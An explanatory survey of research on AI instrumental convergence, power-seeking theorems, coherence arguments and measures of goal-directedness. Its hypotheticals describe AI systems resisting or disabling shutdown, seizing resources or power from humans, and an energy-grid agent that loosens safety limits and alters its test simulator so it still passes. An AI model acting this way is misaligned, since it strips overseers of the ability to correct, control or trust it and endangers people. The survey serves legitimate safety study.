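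### Means that suit almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It couldn't win games while switched off, and more computing power would help it win more. Omohundro also expected advanced AI systems to improve themselves and to protect their utility functions from change. An AI with the goal of making paperclips, for example, would predict that a version of itself with another goal would make fewer.

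In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals because these would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He paired this with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If the orthogonality thesis were false, every sufficiently intelligent AI might have a harmless goal.

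Omohundro had called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word misleading. Filing a tax return helps people with many different goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. Likewise, the AI has a reason to protect itself only as long as doing so is useful.

Bostrom lists many cases in which an agent may not pursue the usual instrumental goals. Software that can copy itself may not care whether one particular copy survives. An agent may change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to become more intelligent. Gathering resources may use more than it brings in, especially for an agent with poor technology or strong competitors. His strongest claims are about a superintelligence without serious rivals that could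 build self-reproducing machines and send them through space. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use resources from elsewhere to defend that planet and to compute better ways of running it.

He also cautioned that one can predict that the agent will pursue the useful means, but not the specific actions it will take to get them. Whether it harms people depends on the situation. An AI that calculates the decimals of π might cooperate with humans while that produced the most decimals, then destroy them once it expected that to produce more.

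Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined Omohundro's paper as one of five case studies. They concluded that it works much better as a warning of what could happen than as an emphatic statement of what must happen, and that it does very well as a simplified, ideal model on which others could base predictions. They generally looked for hidden assumptions in a prediction. Finding one usually narrows the prediction to cases where the assumption holds, but makes it more likely to be true. The theorems that followed Omohundro's paper have made many of its assumptions explicit.

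### An agent that doesn't care about one region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a set of regions, each in some state. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region. Actions can use up resources and produce new ones, and some are possible only with certain resources, such as the energy for a journey. The agent gives each region's final state a utility, adds these up, and follows the plan with the highest total.

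Suppose that people live in one of the regions and that the agent is indifferent to that region, meaning it contributes the same utility whatever state it ends up in. Suppose also that the agent could obtain resources there by a plan that returns at least the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy it took to make them. The main theorem is that if those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the people's region.

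For example, suppose the factory AI can make at most 1,000,000 paperclips without anything from the people's region, and 1,200,000 with that region's steel, after accounting for all the resources it uses. Let c be the fixed utility that the region contributes.

1. Any plan that takes nothing from the region scores at most 1,000,000 + c.
2. The plan that takes the steel scores 1,200,000 + c.
3. Since c is the same in both, the second plan scores higher, so no plan that takes nothing can be optimal.

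This result depends on the agent being indifferent to the state of the region. Indifference makes c the same whether the people are thriving or dead, so their fate cancels out of the comparison. A further theorem relaxes this assumption slightly. If the state of the region can change the agent's total utility by at most 150,000, the agent still does better by taking the steel, because the gain is 200,000. If it can change the total by 250,000, the theorem no longer applies, and the choice depends on which states of the region the agent prefers.

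The theorem also requires that the resources be worth more than those the agent uses to get them, including any it uses to overcome resistance. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider this likely for a powerful agent, since each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in its living matter. They add that plentiful resources elsewhere wouldn't protect people, because an agent that gains from both places has reason to use both.

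But the theorem's conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because "taking resources" includes any action in the region that produces a new resource, such as putting solar panels on an empty roof. Whether the agent also tears down the houses depends on what else it could gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that it would trade with people as long as trade brought in more than force did. They expect the trading to end if the agent becomes much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

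A toy model called the Bit Universe gives a more destructive case. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If it is indifferent to the people's region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every bit in that region, except perhaps one. As long as two unburnt bits remain there and a 0 remains elsewhere, it can do better by burning one of the two and using the energy to flip the 0.

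Even if the agent cares about the people's region, it turns bits there into 1s and burns the rest, leaving at most one 0. People who wanted some other pattern lose it. This clearly illustrates how a maximiser could destroy something without aiming to, but nobody in the Bit Universe resists, and burning a bit never has side effects.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call their mathematics easy and acknowledge that it isn't suited to finding when a bounded agent would start acting this way. Their agent always finds the best plan and is not part of the world it changes.

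Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, objects that the AI in the formal model never has to worry about breaking down. Neyer, who describes himself as an amateur in this field, had worked on the reliability of Google's data centres, where he learned how hard it is to make a robot plug optical cables back in reliably. He argues that a real AI would depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them, without fully understanding any of these, so it might be very gentle for fear of killing itself by accident.

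In a comment, Richard Ngo called this a good argument against an AI suddenly killing everyone, but not against an AI gradually automating people's work until it no longer needs them. That seems right, because in the model, an AI that kills the people who keep the power on loses more than it gains. This could change once machines can do their work.

### One outcome or ninety-nine

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start with a utility function and work out which plans it favours. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and four colleagues, investigates what most utility functions favour.

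Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors, with one outcome behind the first and 99 behind the second, and it can have any one outcome behind the door it picks. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw each outcome's utility independently from the same distribution, one in which ties practically never occur. Each outcome then has a 1 per cent chance of being the best, so an agent that maximises utility will pick the second door 99 per cent of the time.

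The same result holds even if the utilities are not drawn independently. If a utility function ranks the outcome behind the first door highest, swapping that outcome's utility with that of any of the 99 outcomes behind the second door produces a function that favours the second door. So each utility function that favours the first door has 99 rearranged versions that favour the second. If all rearrangements are equally likely, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the second door.

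Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Their symmetry conditions serve the same purpose as the swaps. Being switched off resembles the first door because the agent then stays in one state forever, while staying on leaves many states within reach. They defined the power of a state roughly as the average value an optimal agent could obtain from it across many possible reward functions. In the door example, if utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the only outcome behind the first door has an average utility of 0.5, and the best of the 99 behind the second has an average of 0.99.

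The difference comes from the agent's control over which outcome it gets, not just from the number of outcomes. If the second door led to one of its 99 outcomes at random, the agent would compare the first outcome with the average of the other 99. With utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would then choose each door half the time. So one has to show that the AI could choose among the ways the future could go if it stays on, not just count them.

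The 99 per cent figure also depends on drawing goals at random, which developers don't do. If they succeeded in building an AI that ranked being switched off on request above everything else, it would take the first door every time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that the theorem covers optimal policies in certain environments and doesn't establish that an arbitrary trained policy will seek power.

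### Procedures that don't optimise

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result beyond optimal agents in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022). Their result is the closest anyone has come to a prediction that holds for many different decision procedures. The procedure must be retargetable, which roughly means that changing one of its settings, such as a utility function, can redirect it from one outcome to many others.

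In the example of the doors, consider a procedure that doesn't maximise utility but picks at random among the outcomes with a utility above 0.8, or among all 100 if none is that good. It responds only to the utilities, which come from the same distribution for every outcome, so it is equally likely to end up with any of the 100. It therefore takes the second door 99 per cent of the time, as do a procedure that always picks the worst outcome and one that picks an outcome blindly. The prediction is the same for all these procedures, however well or badly they choose, because 99 of the 100 outcomes are behind the second door.

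But this result doesn't hold for every procedure. One that tosses a coin to choose a door goes through each door half the time, and one that its designers have fixed on the first door never takes the second. In both cases, changing the utilities has no effect on how the door is chosen. Retargetability is therefore an assumption that some procedures don't satisfy, though developers have a strong reason to satisfy it. They want a training method that can produce a system for whatever task a customer has, and one that could produce only one kind of behaviour would have little commercial value.

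Turner and Tadepalli applied the idea to training as well as to single choices. Their example was the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must leave the first room to reach most of what the game contains. If changing the reward can steer the training method towards any of those things, most rewards will produce a player that leaves the room. The corresponding worry about AI in the world is that most tasks one could train a system to do are easier with more control. However, "most" refers to all the possible settings of the procedure, and developers choose only a few.

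In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár examined the role of training. Many goals can fit the same training rewards. They called these goals the training-compatible goal set and assumed that the agent learns one of them. They then considered a new situation in which the agent can accept or avoid shutdown, and proved under simplifying assumptions that it will probably avoid shutdown.

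A variation on the doors shows how this could happen and how training could prevent it. Suppose training has fixed the utility of shutdown at 0.9 and left the utilities of the 99 other outcomes random between 0 and 1. The probability that at least one of them exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9⁹⁹, or about 99.997 per cent, so the agent almost certainly avoids shutdown even though it assigns shutdown a high utility. If training had fixed that utility at 0.9999, the probability would be only about 1 per cent. Training could also teach the agent something general, such as that every outcome reached by evading shutdown is bad, and then the 99 utilities would not be random. Experiments are needed to find out how trained networks extend what they have learned to new situations.

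### How strong the bias is

A bias can be real and still predict very little. Suppose an agent must choose among 1,000 doors, one of which leads to two outcomes and the rest to one each. If its utilities are random, the agent is twice as likely to choose the door with two outcomes as any other particular door, but the probability of that choice is only 2 in 1,001, or about 0.2 per cent.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow worked out which biases remain when an agent's desires are random. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving the agent's desires, and having more choices later. He didn't find biases towards the rest of Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that the biases he found give at best weak support to the prediction of an existential catastrophe.

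David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the theorems about power don't establish what their authors think they do, and don't strongly support fears of catastrophe. Both critics argue that the case for expecting AI systems to seek power is missing or too weak, but neither claims to have shown that they won't, as Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).

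The theorems are certainly far from enough to predict a catastrophe. An agent that keeps its options open might do so by saving its work, charging its battery or learning a language. To predict disaster, one also has to show that its makers will fail to train the tendency out of it, that it can gain power over humanity, and that people would lose by this. Tarsney notes that one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and are all so deferential that any of them could change the order. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power comes at least partly at the others' expense.

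Gallow's weak bias also offers only limited comfort. Tarsney remarks that a fifty-fifty chance that the first superintelligent AI seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. It would be more useful to know how often an agent would seek power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. Answering that requires assumptions about where its goals come from and what it would lose by trying, and none of these theorems provides them.

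### When more power predicts a choice

Tarsney tries to state what is right about the power argument with fewer assumptions than the earlier theorems. His agent maximises expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events. Its utility function comes from a random process that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no range of utility functions, and practically never makes the agent value everything equally. He measures the agent's power in a position by the set of lotteries it could bring about from there, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability.

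In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones. The agent can't do worse in the first position, and with some goals it does better. Suppose the extra lotteries help with 10 per cent of goals, and that the agent tosses a coin when it has no preference. It then picks the first, more powerful position for that 10 per cent of goals and half the time for the other 90 per cent, which gives a probability of 55 per cent.

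The prediction becomes a near-certainty if the more powerful position lets the agent shift a little more probability from any outcome to any other. More electricity or computing power might do this by making every plan a little more likely to succeed. Whatever the agent wants, as long as it wants something, it can then make a better outcome more likely and a worse one less likely, so it chooses the more powerful position with probability 1. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain that position. Gallow warns that one can define power so that its usefulness is trivial. The result partly answers this warning because it also covers choices in which gaining power has a downside.

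Tarsney argues that survival usually fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore it. But he concedes that such cases are rare, because nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities while opening others.

He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice between two abilities when there are ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the agent's expected utility when it makes the best use of each ability.

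| | Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.11 |
| Make one outcome three times as likely | 0.92 | 0.25 |

An agent satisfied by every outcome but one prefers the ability to avoid that outcome, while an agent satisfied by only one outcome prefers the ability that makes it more likely. If nearly all goals are of one kind, nearly all agents choose the ability that suits that kind. Someone who doesn't know how the goals arise therefore can't say which ability gives more power, in any sense of power that predicts the choice.

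The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than that, and Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. But the agent still has to weigh the power against the risk of failing to get it. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent, a failed attempt is worth 0, and cooperating with people is worth 0.8. The agent makes the attempt only if the chance of success exceeds 80 per cent. If cooperating is worth only 0.1, a chance of just over 10 per cent is enough.

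The prediction is strongest for an AI that could plausibly take over and gains little from the world as it is. It may be relatively uninformative in a world with many powerful agents, where even the strongest can't hope for near-absolute power. How informative the theorems are about future AI therefore depends on how far ahead of everyone else one system could get, and none of them covers that question. Tarsney also doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and they could have values that make them averse to seeking power.

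### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

The theorems about power treat the agent's goal as random. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, instead assume that a designer has tried to communicate the right goal and has partly succeeded. They call an objective "consequentialist" if it depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. The designer's true preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent gets an approximation. The agent then learns how the world works and picks the policy that scores best on that approximation.

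They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the result of the best policy that uses no information about the world or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there harmlessly. The second is the result when a very capable agent with full knowledge of the world maximises the best available objective that is unrelated to the designer's preferences. They expect this to be far worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two. The definition doesn't refer to deaths, and amounts to doing considerably worse than an AI that does nothing useful.

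Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designer's preferences that the objective must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits of information ≥ D / p

D = V × log₂(V / v) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V) / (1 − v))

- V is the threshold, the average true reward that the agent must reach to avoid catastrophe.
- v is the expected true reward at the second baseline, plus half its standard deviation.
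- p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the worlds it might be in. The formula uses the outcome with the highest such chance.

D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. Dividing by p makes the requirement much larger because any single acceptable outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to pick out enough of them that the agent can probably reach one.

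Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its reward depends on having few outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. These changes increase both the reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A company could change the reward to rule out this trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

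The amount of information the theorem requires depends on V, v and p. Suppose V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a billion. D is then about 2.3, and the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. This is far less than the text used to train a large language model, although that text isn't all about what people want. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger amounts. In their example, an outcome is the whole future history of the software, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

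That estimate relies on the theorem's strongest condition, that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned people hate one blackout would then learn nothing about whether they hate another. Human preferences aren't like this, a limitation Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. In a second theorem, they sort outcomes into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward, so the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not between groups. They argue that this changes little, assuming outcomes in a group are about equally reachable.

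The assumption seems doubtful for large groups. "The grid works all year" covers a vast number of possible histories, and a capable agent could almost certainly bring about at least one of them, even if it could bring about very few of them. For that group p would be close to 1, so the multiplier 1/p would have little effect. The theorem therefore replaces a vague worry with the specific question of how much an AI can learn about outcomes nobody has described from the outcomes people have described.

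Under these conditions the agent's competence makes it dangerous, and another result shows that limiting competence can help. For any limit on how much information the objective can contain, some objective within that limit does better than the useless baseline if the agent stays close enough to harmless default behaviour. This requires that some of the equally good uninformed policies turn out better than others in the real world. The approach resembles the quantilizer, which also gains safety by optimising less.

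The theorems also assume that the objective stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent might avoid catastrophe by asking the designer about uncertain cases and updating its objective as it works. They write that their results apply to any objective that today's development methods produce, but they note that companies usually train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with frozen parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything during use. It might behave as if it were, but the theorems don't establish whether it does.

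### From a useful means to a chosen action

Arguments about instrumental goals often compare two actions. One such argument is that an AI will resist being switched off because it would produce more paperclips by staying on. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such a comparison shows only that the agent prefers one action to the other, not that the preferred action is the best one available. Observing that most successful agents have a lot of resources is not enough either, because something else may explain both their success and their resources.

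In the factory example, disabling the off switch yields 990,000 paperclips and leaving it alone yields 950,000. But suppose the AI could also promise the owners regular inspections in return for an uninterrupted production run, and that this would yield 995,000. The AI would then leave the switch alone, even though disabling it still yields more than leaving it alone without the promise. To predict that the AI disables the switch, we would have to show that every harmless plan it could find yields fewer paperclips.

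The theorem about regions covers every plan, so its conclusion is very general. All the best plans take something from the place where people live, but the theorem doesn't determine whether the AI buys it, collects it from an empty roof or kills for it. Predicting a specific destructive action requires facts about the alternatives, such as what the owners would agree to and how well they could defend themselves.

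Those facts can change as the AI becomes more capable. Seizing the region's power supply would yield ten million paperclips if it succeeded and none if it failed. The agreement with the owners would yield 995,000, so the AI would prefer it only while the seizure's chance of success was below 9.95 per cent, which is barely above the earlier threshold of 9.9 per cent. The agreement that saved the off switch therefore does little to protect the power supply. If the seizure had an even chance of success, the owners would have to offer the AI a harmless way to make more than five million paperclips to prevent it.

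## Whether a capable system must choose by expected utility

Almost every calculation so far has assumed that the factory AI ranks its plans by expected utility. Many people who worry about advanced AI think this assumption is safe whatever the AI's design, because they think any sufficiently capable system would choose as if it maximised expected utility. Their argument starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

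### Four axioms and a utility function

The theorem is about an agent's preferences between lotteries over outcomes. It uses four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after someone mixes both with the same chance of getting some third lottery instead.
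- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when the chance of X is high enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when the chance of Z is high enough.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

One can find an AI's utility function by offering it gambles. Suppose the factory AI could end up with no paperclips, one million or ten million, and we assign the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If the AI is indifferent between getting one million for certain and a gamble with a 0.3 chance of ten million and a 0.7 chance of none, the utility of one million is 0.3. For an AI that values every paperclip equally, it would be 0.1. Both AIs satisfy the axioms, and neither has to calculate expected utilities,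 since the utility function only summarises their choices.

### The money pump

Suppose the AI has $100 and a contract with steel supplier A. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to switch to a supplier it prefers. It pays a broker a dollar to swap its contract for one with C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has the contract it started with and $97. After 33 rounds it has $1 left.

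The AI has violated the transitivity axiom, and philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets a stricter standard, under which the agent must lose even though it knows in advance which decisions it will face. The broker's scheme can fail this test. Suppose the AI knows about all three offers and knows that refusing one ends the dealing. It can predict that it would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would take it from C back to A. Since it prefers C to A, it refuses the second swap. It therefore stops after paying one dollar for C, and is left with something it prefers to what it had. Exploiting an agent with foresight requires a more elaborate money pump, and philosophers have designed some.

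Stephen Omohundro, whose paper on AI "drives" appeared in 2008, had already used the idea of exploitation to predict how AI systems would choose, and Yudkowsky later developed the argument. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. If a system violates any of the four axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
2. Developers will put great effort into making advanced AI competent. Being exploitable is a form of incompetence, so advanced AI won't be exploitable.
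3. Advanced AI will therefore satisfy the axioms and, by the theorem, choose as if it maximised expected utility.

### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion predicts nothing, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator only twitches. But a utility function can give 1 for each movement the robot actually makes in its circumstances and 0 for any other. No other behaviour could score higher, so the robot maximises this function perfectly, even though it isn't pursuing anything.

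The same construction works for the victim of a money pump. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Perhaps it valued a banana above an apple at the first swap, a carrot above a banana at the second, and an apple above a carrot at the third. If so, its preferences don't conflict, and it was maximising expected utility while it lost threepence. Similarly, a factory AI that disables its off switch and one that leaves it alone each maximise some utility function.

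The theorem constrains behavior more if utility can depend only on the state of the world, and not on the actions that led there. The fruit trader ends in a state like the one it started in, but with less money, which is a mistake if it values money. But we would then need a reason to think an AI would care only about states. Shah thought there were good reasons to expect goal-directed AI, for example that people will want systems that get things done, but these reasons come from facts about people and how they build AI, not from the axioms. He also imagined a world without chance, in which the AI can predict everything. The theorem would then require little more than transitive preferences, but an AI with a bad goal would be just as dangerous as in our world.

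Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesian theory deals with agents that lack a true hypothesis, accepted this core point but thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky's argument. She read Yudkowsky as claiming only that expected utility is the right mathematics for describing an agent if it is goal-directed, not that the theorem gives an agent goals. She agreed that this version of the argument also predicts little without further restrictions on the utility function, and concluded that theorists should look for better assumptions than those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. She still wanted theorists to study goal-directed agents, because such agents are the main source of the danger and may also be needed to defend against it.

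A commenter under Shah's essay argued that training supplies the missing restriction. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and the reward usually depends on outcomes. It therefore selects against a policy that runs in circles, even if some strange utility function would rate the circles highly. Another commenter called the argument valid but noted that it rests on a premise about training that people often leave unstated. That seems right, so the prediction is only as reliable as our knowledge of what training produces.

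### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), where he found that none of the theorems cited for it supports it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention exploitation. "Dutch book" results show that an agent can be led into a guaranteed loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but they don't restrict its preferences. The complete class theorem is about policies that can't be improved on in some circumstances without doing worse in others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The premise therefore depends on money-pump arguments, which make assumptions of their own.

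Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it choose the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent them, because if the two options had equal utility, improving one would give it higher utility than the other.

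Someone can try to exploit the gap by offering the agent the album in exchange for its egg and a dollar. The agent has no preference between the two options, so it may accept. It then gets an offer to swap the album for the egg alone. It has no preference here either, and if it accepts, it has lost a dollar for nothing.

But its preferences don't require it to accept both offers. Thornley suggests that such an agent could follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then keep the album and refuse the egg alone, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the rule protects it from every money pump of this kind and never requires it to act against a preference.

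A commenter replied that a money pump combined with the complete class theorem yields the kind of theorem Thornley said didn't exist. Thornley answered that the pump rules out only cycles of preference, which is less than transitivity requires, and that his rule defeats money pumps for completeness anyway. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works if the aim is only to model an AI's behavior. An observer can't easily tell an agent that keeps the album because of Thornley's rule from one that prefers the album to the egg. But an observer who explains the choice as a preference would have to let the agent's preferences depend on what it had turned down earlier, which comes close to Shah's construction.

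Thornley has since proposed training AI systems to have a preferential gap between being shut down early and running longer, while still preferring better results among runs of equal length. In the factory, a full run yields 1,000,000 paperclips if the AI leaves the off switch alone and 990,000 if it disables the switch first. An AI that compares only runs of equal length would leave the switch alone, so violating the completeness axiom would protect its owners.

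### Why a capable system might stay exploitable

Bales finds fault with both premises of the argument. The first also fails for continuity. An AI might refuse to accept any risk of some particular disaster, however small. It would then pay a penny to avoid that risk whether it was 10 per cent, 0.01 per cent or one in a billion. Each payment reduces the risk, so this isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish.

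Against the second premise, Bales points out that successful organisations can be exploitable. Suppose three directors rank a company's options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Companies face harsh competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Even if each director ranks three options consistently, a majority can prefer X to Y, another majority Y to Z, and another Z to X, so the board as a whole has no consistent ranking.

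A money pump does no harm unless somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can make the necessary offers. Anyone that determined could instead use fraud or threats, which also work on agents that satisfy every axiom. Making an AI fully consistent also takes effort that developers could spend on improving, say, its understanding of financial markets. Choosing exactly as a maximiser would is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. An AI with circular preferences might not even want to build a consistent successor. If it prefers C to A, it would think a successor that paid to give up C for A was wasting money to make things worse.

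Bales therefore expects the pressure for competence to push AI systems only partway towards maximising expected utility, mostly in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk. He also suggests that a formal model of how an AGI decides may sometimes matter less than whether AGIs will be goal-directed and choose suitable means in some broad sense, and what goals they will have. For example, an AI that aims to win chess games, with no limit on when, where or how many, has far more reason to acquire resources than one that aims to win only the present game.

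The factory example supports him. An AI with circular preferences among steel suppliers can still prefer 990,000 paperclips to 950,000 and disable its off switch to get the larger number. Refuting the argument from exploitation therefore does little to show that an AI is safe.

### Goals as a matter of internal cognition

If "goal-directed" is to replace "maximises expected utility", it needs a meaning that excludes the twitching robot. Richard Ngo proposed in 2020 to define it by what goes on inside a system. He distinguished the objective for which designers or evolution selected a system from any goal of its own. An insect helps to maintain a complex society without having that as a goal. In Ngo's account, a system is goal-directed to the extent that it has six traits:

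- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it judges plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: effects that are far away or far in the future influence its choice.
- Coherence: its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best.
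- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Each trait comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. A calculator probably has none of them, while a navigation app has a little consequentialism because it avoids congested roads. A factory AI without scale might run its factory well and never consider the region's power supply. Ngo thought these traits would not appear just because a system became intelligent, and that training would have to select for them. But he expected economic pressure to favour such training, because an AI that works out for itself how to reach a goal is more useful. He noted that a highly goal-directed AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to people might never try to gain influence.

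A system can do damage with few of these traits. Another comment on Shah's essay describes a hypothetical chess program in which a neural network controls how the search for moves expands. If a very wide search early in the game exhausts the computer's memory, the operating system may shut down other programs to free some. The chess program can then search further and win more often, so training reinforces the wide search, and the program learns to cause competing software to be shut down without having any representation of that software.

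Ngo's account is also hard to apply, because someone has to examine the system's internal workings to find out how it plans.

### Goals as a prediction about behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) judge how goal-directed a system is by its behaviour. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares how well two hypotheses predict what a system does: that it is optimising a given utility function with some degree of skill, and that it acts at random.

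Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The calculation goes like this:

1. For each level of skill, take the most random behaviour that reaches it. Here the probability of moving towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), where β measures skill. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it almost always moves towards the cheese.
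2. Choose the β that predicts the real mouse best. This is ln 2, which makes the probability 0.8.
3. Score the prediction by the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
4. Score the random hypothesis in the same way: ln 0.5, or about −0.69.
5. Subtract the second score from the first. The mouse's goal-directedness is about 0.19.

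A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident, and one that moves at random scores 0. Multiplying the utility function by 2 doesn't change the score, and a system that can't affect a variable has no goal-directedness towards it.

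The measure avoids Shah's problem only if one chooses the right variables. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score if the utility function can refer to the policy's actions. They therefore consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A measurement can also miss a goal if nobody thought to include the relevant variable. It covers only the situations in which someone observed the system, so a factory AI that never had a chance to seize the power supply could score zero for that goal and still pursue it later. The measure may be intractable to compute for large systems, and MacDermott and colleagues tested it only on small grid worlds, where the score fell as they made a policy more random.

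### Degrees of goal-directedness and degrees of danger

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that "goal-directed" covers systems with very different risks. The case for catastrophe depends on systems that take any effective opportunity to advance their goals. Economic pressure may instead produce a weaker kind, which she called a pseudo-agent. Her spectrum runs from a thermostat, through a system that also controls the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

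Grace wrote that every physical agent is a pseudo-agent to some degree, because nobody can compute the best action in every situation. One could build a robot from a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do so or trying to become more consistent. If full maximisers tend to do damage, companies would have a reason to build systems that are far from full maximisers. Grace observed that employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

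Grace accepted that inconsistency gives a system some reason to change itself, but doubted that the changes would always make it more consistent. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict in how it treats oranges and pears, and lowers the value it places on oranges to match pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges, but its preferences still run in a circle from apples to bananas to oranges to pears and back to apples.

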